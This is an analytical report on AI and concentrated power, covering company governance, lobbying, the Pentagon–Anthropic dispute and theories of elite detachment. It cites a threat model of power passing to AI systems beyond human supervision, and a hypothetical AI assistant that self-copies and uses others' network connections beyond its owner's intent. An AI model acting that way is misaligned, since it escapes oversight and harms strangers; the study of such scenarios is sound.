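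Drago and Laine are closer to Kulveit and colleagues on how the change would happen, since both explain it by incentives, but they differ on who would benefit. Drago and Laine think people who own a great deal when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that much of the power may pass to AI systems, which would work too fast for any human owner to supervise, and cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Today's rich are better placed than those aristocrats because they can buy shares in the new industry, while many aristocrats were tied to land. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, there would be no elite at all, or one that rules in name only.

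*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual change, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled when machines could do nine tasks out of ten, the people who did the tenth would keep their leverage and might even gain some. A coup would require less progress, because a ruler would need to replace only the soldiers and officials who could stop him.

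Coups and drift are also less distinct than the disagreement suggests, because drift can make a coup easier. A ministry that replaces its officials to save money removes people who might one day have refused an unlawful order, even if no one intends that effect. A later leader could then seize power with far fewer accomplices. The evidence from 2026 supports only the early part of the drift, in a few kinds of office work.

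### Work that people might keep

Past automation has created work as well as destroying it. About four in ten American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than two in a hundred do now, yet most people who want jobs have them. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) found in *New Frontiers* that about six in ten American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Anyone who predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment therefore has to explain why it differs from past automation.

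Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know when to use it. AI can increasingly do both, so it might learn any new kind of work as quickly as people do. The usual precedent is horses. Their numbers in the United States grew through most of the nineteenth century, as railways created more local haulage, then fell from about 26 million (counting mules) around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The answer is sound if AI becomes that general, but this is still a forecast, and the slow growth in software releases suggests that people still have plenty to do.

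Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. Drago and Laine consider teachers, whom most parents would prefer to machines. They reply that this demand will not help if governments have no incentive to fund schools. But this reply assumes that parents' votes no longer count, which they would need to show for a democracy. Unlike the objection from past automation, this one depends on whether voters can still influence governments, rather than on what the technology can do.

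AI itself needs people to make its chips in a few factories, to power, cool and repair its data centres, and to design its models. Some of these people have refused to support military uses of AI. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons.

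The power of such refusals depends on how many people the industry needs. In *Carbon Democracy*, Timothy Mitchell (2011) argues that coal helped workers win political rights because large numbers of miners and railwaymen could stop the supply. Oil needed fewer workers and flowed through pipelines, so strikes were less of a threat. AI looks more like oil, since its specialists are few. They are also well paid, and their leverage mainly protects themselves. They would lose even that leverage if AI learned to do AI research.

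Specialists can also lose the legal right to refuse to work. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had gone on strike illegally, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights running. An elite could change the law on strikes or order key staff to stay at work. But the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where engineers work under a different government, and that would be harder to change.

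### Power without production

Retired people are the best evidence that governments do not look after only those who are useful to them. Most do no paid work, and they cannot strike or fight. Yet in the United States, Social Security and Medicare, which give them pensions and health care, make up about a third of federal spending. Their votes help to explain this. In the 2024 election, about 75 per cent of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 18 to 24.

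Pensioners in Britain recently got the government to reverse most of a benefit cut without withholding any work, because they and their sympathisers could vote for someone else. In July 2024 a new Labour government announced that about ten million pensioners would lose a yearly payment towards their heating. The party did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the payment to about nine million of them.

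Drago and Laine can accept much of this. They say that powerful people care about others both because others bring in money and because they can affect who keeps power, through votes or threats. They also think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. A better reply is that pensioners live among people who are still needed. Today's workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Many pensioners paid into the system for decades and can claim to have earned what they get, and many own their homes. A government that cancelled elections would face workers who could strike and soldiers who might refuse to help. Nobody knows how long the vote would last in a country where almost everyone was in the pensioners' position and machines guarded the government.

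Pensioners' votes have protected their incomes but have not given them control of foreign policy or industry. Hadshar describes a future in which nobody has a job and candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, while a few oligarchs decide on war and investment. Retired voters are good evidence that people without work could stay comfortable under such an arrangement, but weaker evidence that they would have a say in the decisions Mills placed at the top.

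Divisions within the elite may give everyone else some protection, because rivals look for allies. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives, anxious to outdo the Liberals, passed a reform that roughly doubled the electorate. Hadshar argues that most powerful people today would lose out if one small group came to control everything through AI, so they have their own reasons to prevent it.

However, allies are worth having only if they can contribute something. The Conservatives hoped that the workers who gained the vote in 1867 would support the party in return at the next election. If AI supplied the money, soldiers and propaganda, the public could offer a faction little except votes, which matter only while the factions agree to let elections decide who governs.

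Pensioners' benefits and much of the public's value as an ally therefore depend on elections, which a united elite could abolish or make meaningless. Rival factions have a reason to keep elections, since each would rather lose an election than lose everything to another faction. That reason lasts only while no faction is sure it could take power without an election.

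## Who controls advanced AI in 2026

Who controls the most capable AI partly determines whether any faction could take power without an election. In 2026 five American companies built most of the leading models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies also built capable models and published many of them for others to run. If the leaders of the five American companies belonged to a power elite like the one Mills described, people would move between the companies, the White House and the military, and the leaders of all three would usually agree on large decisions about AI.

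### Who can release or withhold a model

In each company, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues decide when to train a model and whether to release it. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so whoever chooses the board has lasting control.

| Company | Chief executive | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | A board whose members the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace |
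| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board whose majority an independent trust appoints and can replace |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | The board of its parent company, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent, since he holds about 61 per cent of the votes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Nobody without his consent, since he controls SpaceX's votes |

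Anthropic disclosed how it is controlled before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders control a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share. The ordinary shareholders together have the other 49.9 per cent. The seven founders together owned roughly a tenth of the company, and each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83.

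However, the founders cannot choose most of the directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes them. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, as one of them. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through the directors it picks.

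In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. If he is right, the trust could restrain a chief executive who had lost his colleagues' support, but not founders and staff who agreed with one another.

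Anthropic's insiders also have a say in who joins the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors, because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. The company says the whole structure protects its mission from investors, but it would also protect the founders if they abandoned that mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from theirs.

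The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power before they let OpenAI reorganise as a business in October 2025. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they would largely be checking themselves.

OpenAI's history shows that a board may be unable to use its formal power. In November 2023 its directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The company could not do without its staff, so Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

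Whoever controls a company can also choose who may use its models. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has opened Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds security flaws in software, to American public-sector teams that pass its vetting. Some participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job the company says would once have taken a larger team several months. Knowing about a flaw lets an organisation repair it but could also let others break in, so Anthropic's choice of users affects national security.

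Competition limits what these people can do with their control. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicates in its filing that it will slow the development of advanced AI only together with the rest of the industry. The company also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Zuckerberg could withhold a model without asking anyone, but he might lose customers to the other four companies.

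Few people control the leading American models. The chief executives, controlling founders, directors and trustees probably number fewer than a hundred. But they control five separate companies and may not act together.

### Movement between the companies and the government

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who went to AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence on government, compiled the list. It searched for former officials who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, judged seniority by their titles and duties, and checked biographies and government records. The group counted investment firms, consultancies and lobbying groups that focus on AI, as well as the companies that build it.

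The number shows that the companies have many contacts among Democrats, but the group gave nothing to compare it with. An American president makes about 4,000 political appointments, and the group did not count how many of Biden's officials went into banking, law or medicine. Mills avoided this problem by starting with the top posts and looking at where the people in them had come from.

The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) reports that 12 of the 13 members of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. The title makes the group's opinion plain, but who holds these posts is easy to check. The council's chairmen are David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office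 and used to be chief of staff at the investor Peter Thiel's firm. Another White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The council only gives advice, but Sacks and Kratsios have also helped to write the administration's AI policy.

AI companies also have ties to the military and the White House. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense now leads OpenAI's national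 security strategy. Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's White House, sits on the safety committee of Anthropic's board.

This pattern resembles the one Mills described, though the ties to the White House are stronger than those to the generals. Shared backgrounds have not always produced the agreement he expected among similar people who move between institutions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was once a senior executive at Uber, yet he has argued more publicly than any other official for keeping Anthropic out of military work.

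### Lobbying and the November elections

Companies and trade groups spent a record $130 million lobbying the federal government about AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ever before.

The industry also paid for two opposing networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results.

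| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate probably overstates its influence, because many of its candidates stood in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the result does not prove that money beat Bores. Politicians may still have taken his loss as a warning.

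The pro-industry group Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Elsewhere the networks mostly avoided close general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by the Intercept which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

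Winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Musk alone put more than $445 million into the elections, nearly four times what the two networks spent together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that roughly $224 million of this went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly all the statewide races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats also took control of Congress. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

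These results are evidence against the idea that AI money controls elections. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it controls policy, because a group that wants to block new laws can succeed even if its candidates lose. A bill normally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as a spokesman for Leading the Future reminded its opponents after the election. Like the interest groups that Gilens and Page studied, the industry will probably find it easier to stop regulation than to get its own laws passed.

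OpenAI's employees also put pressure on Brockman, one of the biggest donors. He had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he dropped the second donation after many employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Employees can therefore influence even how their leaders use personal wealth, but they did not stop the first donation, and the group carried on without the second.

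### What the executives believe

People who run rival companies could still rule together if they wanted the same things. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for a common outlook in their published writing. He listed the heads and technology chiefs of the leading AI companies and Nvidia, the managing partners of four venture capital firms, and Zuckerberg and Musk, 19 people in all. He then searched for essays, articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and chose two texts by each of the seven people who had written most.

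He coded these 14 texts sentence by sentence for an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems, which he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine. Sentences that express this trust or dismiss worries about AI count towards it. Sentences that dispute it, admit a risk or propose a remedy other than technology count against it. Each kind of sentence has a weight of 1 or 2, and he measured all counts per thousand words. He then calculated

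adherence = points for − points against

Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences describing technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four placing efficiency above everything else (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points for the doctrine. If the text also has 3 points per 1,000 words against the doctrine, its adherence score is 8 − 3 = 5. A second score measures balance by dividing the smaller total by the sum of both. Here it is 3 ÷ 11, or about 0.27, where 0.5 would mean the two sides are equal.

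The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied so much that Pérez-Urbina denies these executives form a single bloc. Two essays by Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, were among the most one-sided in favour of it. Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy were strongly against it, while an essay he published a year later mixed high hopes with warnings. Ten of the 14 texts both promised an almost perfect future and presented technology as the main driver of progress. Many acknowledged risks, but often only to offer more technology as the answer.

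The study's evidence is limited. The final set of texts leaves out 12 of the 19 people, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Only four of the 14 texts predate ChatGPT, so they provide little support for the claim that enthusiasm rose after its release. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself, and executives write essays partly for publicity. Still, the range of views he found matches how these people later spent their money. Andreessen and Amodei, for example, backed opposite sides in the 2026 elections.

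### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious conflict between an AI company and the American government concerned the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In March the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred it and its products from Pentagon contracts. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) notes that no American company had received this label before.

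The military kept relying on Claude for some months after the ban, even though the Pentagon had publicly called its supplier a danger. Abiri cites several accounts that Claude was the main AI tool of the command that ran the American strikes on Iran in March. It was part of a system that assessed intelligence and identified targets, and it was too deeply embedded in classified networks to remove quickly.

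Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first. She found it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional punishment for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

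The appeals court relied on a broader definition of risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

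After the ruling, the government may be able to use this power against any domestic supplier whose limits on its technology conflict with military needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The government opposed this request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

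The Pentagon excluded Anthropic but did not obtain unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic kept its limits on Claude's use, but says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Investors still paid $81.3 billion for its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That was more than any company had raised in a first public sale. The next day Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts. He said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". Other parts of the government can still use Mythos to find security flaws.

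The Pentagon was able to exclude Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which took over some of the work. In July OpenAI said that its contracts also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If these limits are as strict as they sound, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. But the two arrangements may differ in who decides whether an operation breaks the limits, which matters more than how the limits are worded.

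Abiri praises Anthropic for resisting, but argues that legislatures and other public bodies should decide whether AI chooses bombing targets, so that the decision doesn't depend on a chief executive's courage. Mills made the same complaint about atomic weapons, though this time the public could follow the dispute in the newspapers as it happened.

### Who prevailed in other disputes

Dahl asked for examples of decisions on which a supposed elite and its rivals wanted different outcomes. The Pentagon case is one, and there are several others from the past year.

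| Dispute | Who wanted what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude, from February 2026 | The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses; Anthropic refused two | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic, which has kept its limits; the case continues |
| Order on the most capable models, May 2026 | Its drafters wanted to regulate them; Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks objected | Trump issued a weaker order |
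| Federal override of state AI laws, from December 2025 | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Trump wanted it; supporters of state regulation did not | Congress has not passed it; Trump has told agencies to challenge some state laws |
| Binding national rules, September 2026 | OpenAI called for them; Trump rejected them | The companies and Trump signed a voluntary accord |
| Data centres, November 2026 | Companies wanted to build them; many residents objected | 43 cities voted to restrict them |

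Business leaders won most clearly on the May order. The Revolving Door Project says that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop it, and that he then brought back a version with softer requirements. Three men with access to the president seem to have changed the policy in private, as Mills would have expected. The Project is a hostile group relaying press reports, so the details may be wrong.

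The same people had less success with the states. Many AI companies prefer one national standard to different rules in every state, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws he considered burdensome. But an order cannot repeal state laws, and Congress did not override them. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, turned to promoting similar laws in large states, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism". The Revolving Door Project considers this an attempt to weaken state laws from within.

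A state can still act against an AI company, as California did with OpenAI. In October OpenAI told the state's governor that it supported requiring shutdown controls and yearly independent audits. In November the state's attorney general nevertheless sued the company over its testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair.

OpenAI's call for national rules is hard to judge. Reuters reported on 9 September that the company wanted mandatory safety regulation. Within days Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

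If OpenAI's public statement reflects what it wanted, OpenAI lost and the president won. But a company may ask for binding rules because it expects them to replace stricter state laws, or because it wants to look responsible while its president pays for a campaign against regulation. It may also sincerely want the rules, but only if they bind its competitors too, since it would lose ground by following them alone. Dahl's test works only if the researcher knows what each side wanted, which the public record does not establish here.

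The Accord is also weak evidence of a united elite. All the leading companies and the president agreed to it, but it committed them to little that could hurt any of them. Anthropic signed it four days after losing in court to the same administration, and the dispute continued. An agreement on profits, military use or a shared limit on the speed of development would be much stronger evidence.

These disputes are not the fair sample that Dahl demanded either. They became public because powerful people disagreed, so the list omits what companies and officials arranged without a dispute, such as routine contracts or tax breaks for data centres. A complete list would probably show more agreement between business and government. It might also include more cases like Huang's lobbying over chip exports, where a company got its way in Washington and then failed in Beijing.

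### Rivals within a small circle

The evidence fits several rival groups within a small, well-connected circle much better than a single elite. These groups share investors, advisers and a general faith in technology, but they disagree about regulation, military use and who should be president. Musk and Zuckerberg might have softened the May order even if one elite controlled AI. But it would then be hard to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI's president paid for opposing campaigns, or why the Pentagon spent most of a year in court against a leading supplier.

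The state is in the stronger position when it deals with one company at a time. It can exclude a supplier, restrict its exports or investigate it, and the September ruling makes exclusion easier. But the companies also have some influence over the state. The administration took the advice of business leaders on the May order, and the Pentagon used a company's software in war even though the company had refused its terms.

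Mills's low opinion of Congress has held up better than his belief in a united elite. The president, the courts, state governments and local voters settled or shaped the disputes in the table, while Congress mostly failed to act. That may change in January 2027, when the new Democratic majorities take their seats. Some of their members have promised to investigate the AI companies, though Trump can veto any bill they pass.

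The balance between the state and the companies also depends on how much the companies compete. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because OpenAI offered a usable alternative. If one company's models became far better than all the others, the government would have to accept that company's terms, take control of it or do without the best AI. The few people who ran the company would then have power that none of the five had in 2026.

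## What it means for an elite to be detached

A ruling elite can be detached in three ways. It can be cut off from the people it rules, so that it makes decisions for millions of people it rarely meets and whose lives it knows little about. It can escape the consequences of its decisions because they fall on other people. It can also stop understanding the systems that carry out its orders. Any of these can make an elite rule badly, and in the third case it may no longer be ruling at all.

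### The secession of the successful

In *The revolt of the elites*, the historian Christopher Lasch (1994) asked whether American elites had cancelled their allegiance to their country. His title reverses *The Revolt of the Masses*, in which the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset complained that ordinary people wanted rights without obligations. In *The treachery of the élites*, Lasch argued that this complaint now better fitted the top fifth of earners, who sent their children to private schools, got health insurance through their employers and hired security guards, and so saw little point in paying for public services. Their work tied them more closely to colleagues in Brussels or Hong Kong than to their fellow citizens. They also increasingly married one another. Lasch borrowed an example from the journalist Mickey Kaus: if a lawyer on $60,000 marries another lawyer and a clerk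 on $20,000 marries another clerk, the $40,000 gap between lawyer and clerk becomes an $80,000 gap between their households.

Lasch drew on the economist Robert Reich, who called this withdrawal "the secession of the successful". In *The Work of Nations*, Reich (1991) traced it to a change in how much Americans depended on one another economically. In the 1950s a strike could stop a giant factory, so unions could demand a growing share of the profits, and most Americans' incomes rose together. Once companies could make standard goods almost anywhere, factory workers lost that leverage. The winners were "symbolic analysts", his term for engineers, consultants, lawyers and others who solve problems using words, numbers and images. They could sell their skills around the world.

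In an interview with C-SPAN about the book, Reich said the top fifth was mixing less with the rest of society and also contributing less money to it. By his figures, the top fifth would have paid about $96 billion more in tax the previous year if the tax system had been as progressive as in 1978. He also said that corporations had paid 44 per cent of local property taxes in 1960 but only 16 per cent by 1991, which left less money for schools.

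The Wilson Quarterly's *Blaming the Elites* counted Lasch's *The Revolt of the Elites* among several recent attacks on the social irresponsibility of people who had gained from two decades of economic change. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed that families were leaving public services but blamed the government, arguing that the services had got worse. Both explanations can be true, since services may decline when rich families leave, which gives others a reason to follow.

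A more serious problem is that Lasch and Reich described the top fifth of Americans, a prosperous class of about 50 million people in the early 1990s. Most of them were dentists, engineers or middle managers with no more say in a war or a bank rescue than anyone else, so the evidence shows only indirectly how the people in Mills's command posts live.

The evidence for separation is also mixed. Reich (1998), in *Do Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cited an estimate that three million American households, about 3 per cent of the total, lived in some twenty thousand gated communities. Even if all of them had been in the top fifth, about 85 per cent of the top fifth would still have lived outside gated communities. The education researchers Richard Murnane and Sean Reardon found that the share of high-income families using private elementary schools stayed fairly stable between 1968 and 2013,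 at less than one in five.

Affluent families separated themselves mainly by moving to places with good public schools and expensive houses. Reardon and Kendra Bischoff found that the share of families in large metropolitan areas who lived in rich or poor neighbourhoods rather than middling ones rose from 15 per cent in 1970 to about a third by 2012. John Logan and colleagues later showed that smaller survey samples had exaggerated the increase after 2000, but the earlier rise is well established.

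Whether an elite lives among people does not determine whether it judges them accurately. In surveys in 2012 and 2014, the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked American state politicians what their constituents thought about issues such as gun control. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors, even though the politicians lived and campaigned in their districts. Broockman and Skovron suggest that the politicians were misled by who contacted them, since conservative citizens were more likely to get in touch with Republican politicians.

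AI could reduce this kind of error by letting a government read every letter it receives and interview thousands of people a day. But it would also remove many unplanned meetings between powerful people and others. An executive with a human staff hears about rents and hospital queues from people who work in the building, and even the residents of a gated community talk to the guard. If machines did those jobs, an elite would learn about the population only by asking, and it would have less reason to ask if it no longer needed the answers.

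AI may also divide the group that Reich described. In 1991 he expected machines to replace cashiers, bank tellers and telephone operators, and he advised young people to become symbolic analysts. In 2026 AI is advancing fastest in symbolic analysts' work. If it replaced most of them, many of the people who had seceded would rejoin those with little bargaining power, and the group left at the top would be far smaller than a fifth.

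### When others bear the costs

Reich gives the example of the Federal Reserve raising interest rates to slow the economy and fight inflation. Some people lose their jobs, mostly those who can least afford to, while the officials who raise the rates keep theirs. The officials may still be right to raise them, but they cannot learn from their own lives how much it harms people.

The worry is much older in business. According to EBSCO, Adam Smith warned that managers of other people's money would take less care than owners, because they would neither gain from good management nor suffer the losses from bad. The collapse of the American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 partly supports his warning. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had taken out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales since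 2000, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. The executives lost a great deal on the shares they still held when the banks failed, but the money they had already taken out had made them rich.

Leaders who share the harm their decisions cause do not necessarily make better ones. About 17 per cent of British army officers died in the First World War, compared with 12 per cent of ordinary soldiers, and the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, lost a son in 1916. The British elite suffered more than its share of the deaths and still kept fighting for two more years. Detachment from results removes one reason for caution, but leaders who are not detached may still ignore it.

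Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, produces the same problem without any dishonesty. Suppose an AI company has assets of $300 billion and is considering a project with a 90 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and a 10 per cent chance of causing $2,000 billion of damage. In billions of dollars, the expected results are

for everyone: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

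for the company: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = +60

The project is a bad bet for society but a good one for the owners, because the company would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage.

AI agents could widen this gap by making it hard to prove whose system caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The small agents that surveyed the connections no longer exist, and nobody accepts responsibility for the agent that approved the change. If courts cannot connect an act to an owner, the owner benefits from using agents without having to compensate the strangers they harm.

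Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a new kind of company that identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. An AI could sign a contract or spend money for the company only with a digital certificate, so investigators could trace each act to the owners. Courts could also take the company's money, which its AI managers would need to pursue their goals. But owners would be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so an owner who understood very little of what the company did might have a good defence.

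The use of AI in war could have a similar effect. A government that fights with machines loses equipment instead of soldiers, so fewer families at home have a reason to object, though the people under attack suffer as much as before.

### Ownership, control and management

Thorstein Veblen's *Absentee Ownership* (1923) described how the owners of industry lost touch with the work. The typical "captain of industry" around 1800, as people remembered him, owned the factory, managed the business, supervised the workers and often designed the machines. As firms grew and technology became more complicated, owners left the factories to engineers and concentrated on finance. Veblen thought this had made owners worse than useless. Factories could produce more than they could sell at a good profit, so owners held back output to keep prices up, which he called sabotage.

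Yet Veblen's absentee owners stayed in charge. The engineers knew how to run the plant, but the owners decided how much it would produce, and law, custom and if necessary the police backed them. Two years earlier, in *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen had imagined engineers taking over American industry by refusing to work for the owners, but he thought they were unlikely to, and they never tried. *Thorstein Veblen's Absentee Ownership in the Age of the Anthropocene*, a reassessment for the book's centenary, finds that his analysis of finance and law has lasted better than his concept of the industrial system.

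In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means distinguished ownership, control and management, which people often confuse. Ownership means having an interest in a company, such as a claim to its profits. Control means having power over it, usually the power to choose its directors. Management means running it. If a child inherits a factory, the child owns it, a guardian controls it, and a hired manager may run it.

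Means showed that someone can control a company while owning little of it. If you own just over half of a company that owns just over half of another, you control the second company with about a quarter of its capital, and you can control a third company in the chain with about an eighth. Bonds and non-voting shares reduce the required stake further. By 1930 the Van Sweringen brothers had used such a chain to control eight large railroads with assets of over $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million.

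| Company, from the top of the pyramid down | Van Sweringen investment as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| General Securities Corporation | 51% |
| Alleghany Corporation | 8% |
| Chesapeake Corporation | 4% |
| Chesapeake and Ohio Railway | less than 1% |
| Hocking Valley Railway | 0.25% |

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle argued that many large companies no longer had a controlling owner. They classified 88 of the 200 largest American corporations as controlled by their managers, because the shares were spread so widely that no shareholder could choose the board. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1 per cent.

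James Burnham argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. He reasoned that people who control access to factories will eventually take the rewards too, so owners who have given up control cannot keep their privileges for long. He expected states to take over industry and managers to run the states, and he saw the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and the New Deal as steps in this direction. But the rise of managers did not end capitalism in the United States, where private ownership survived and shareholders later regained much of their influence over chief executives.

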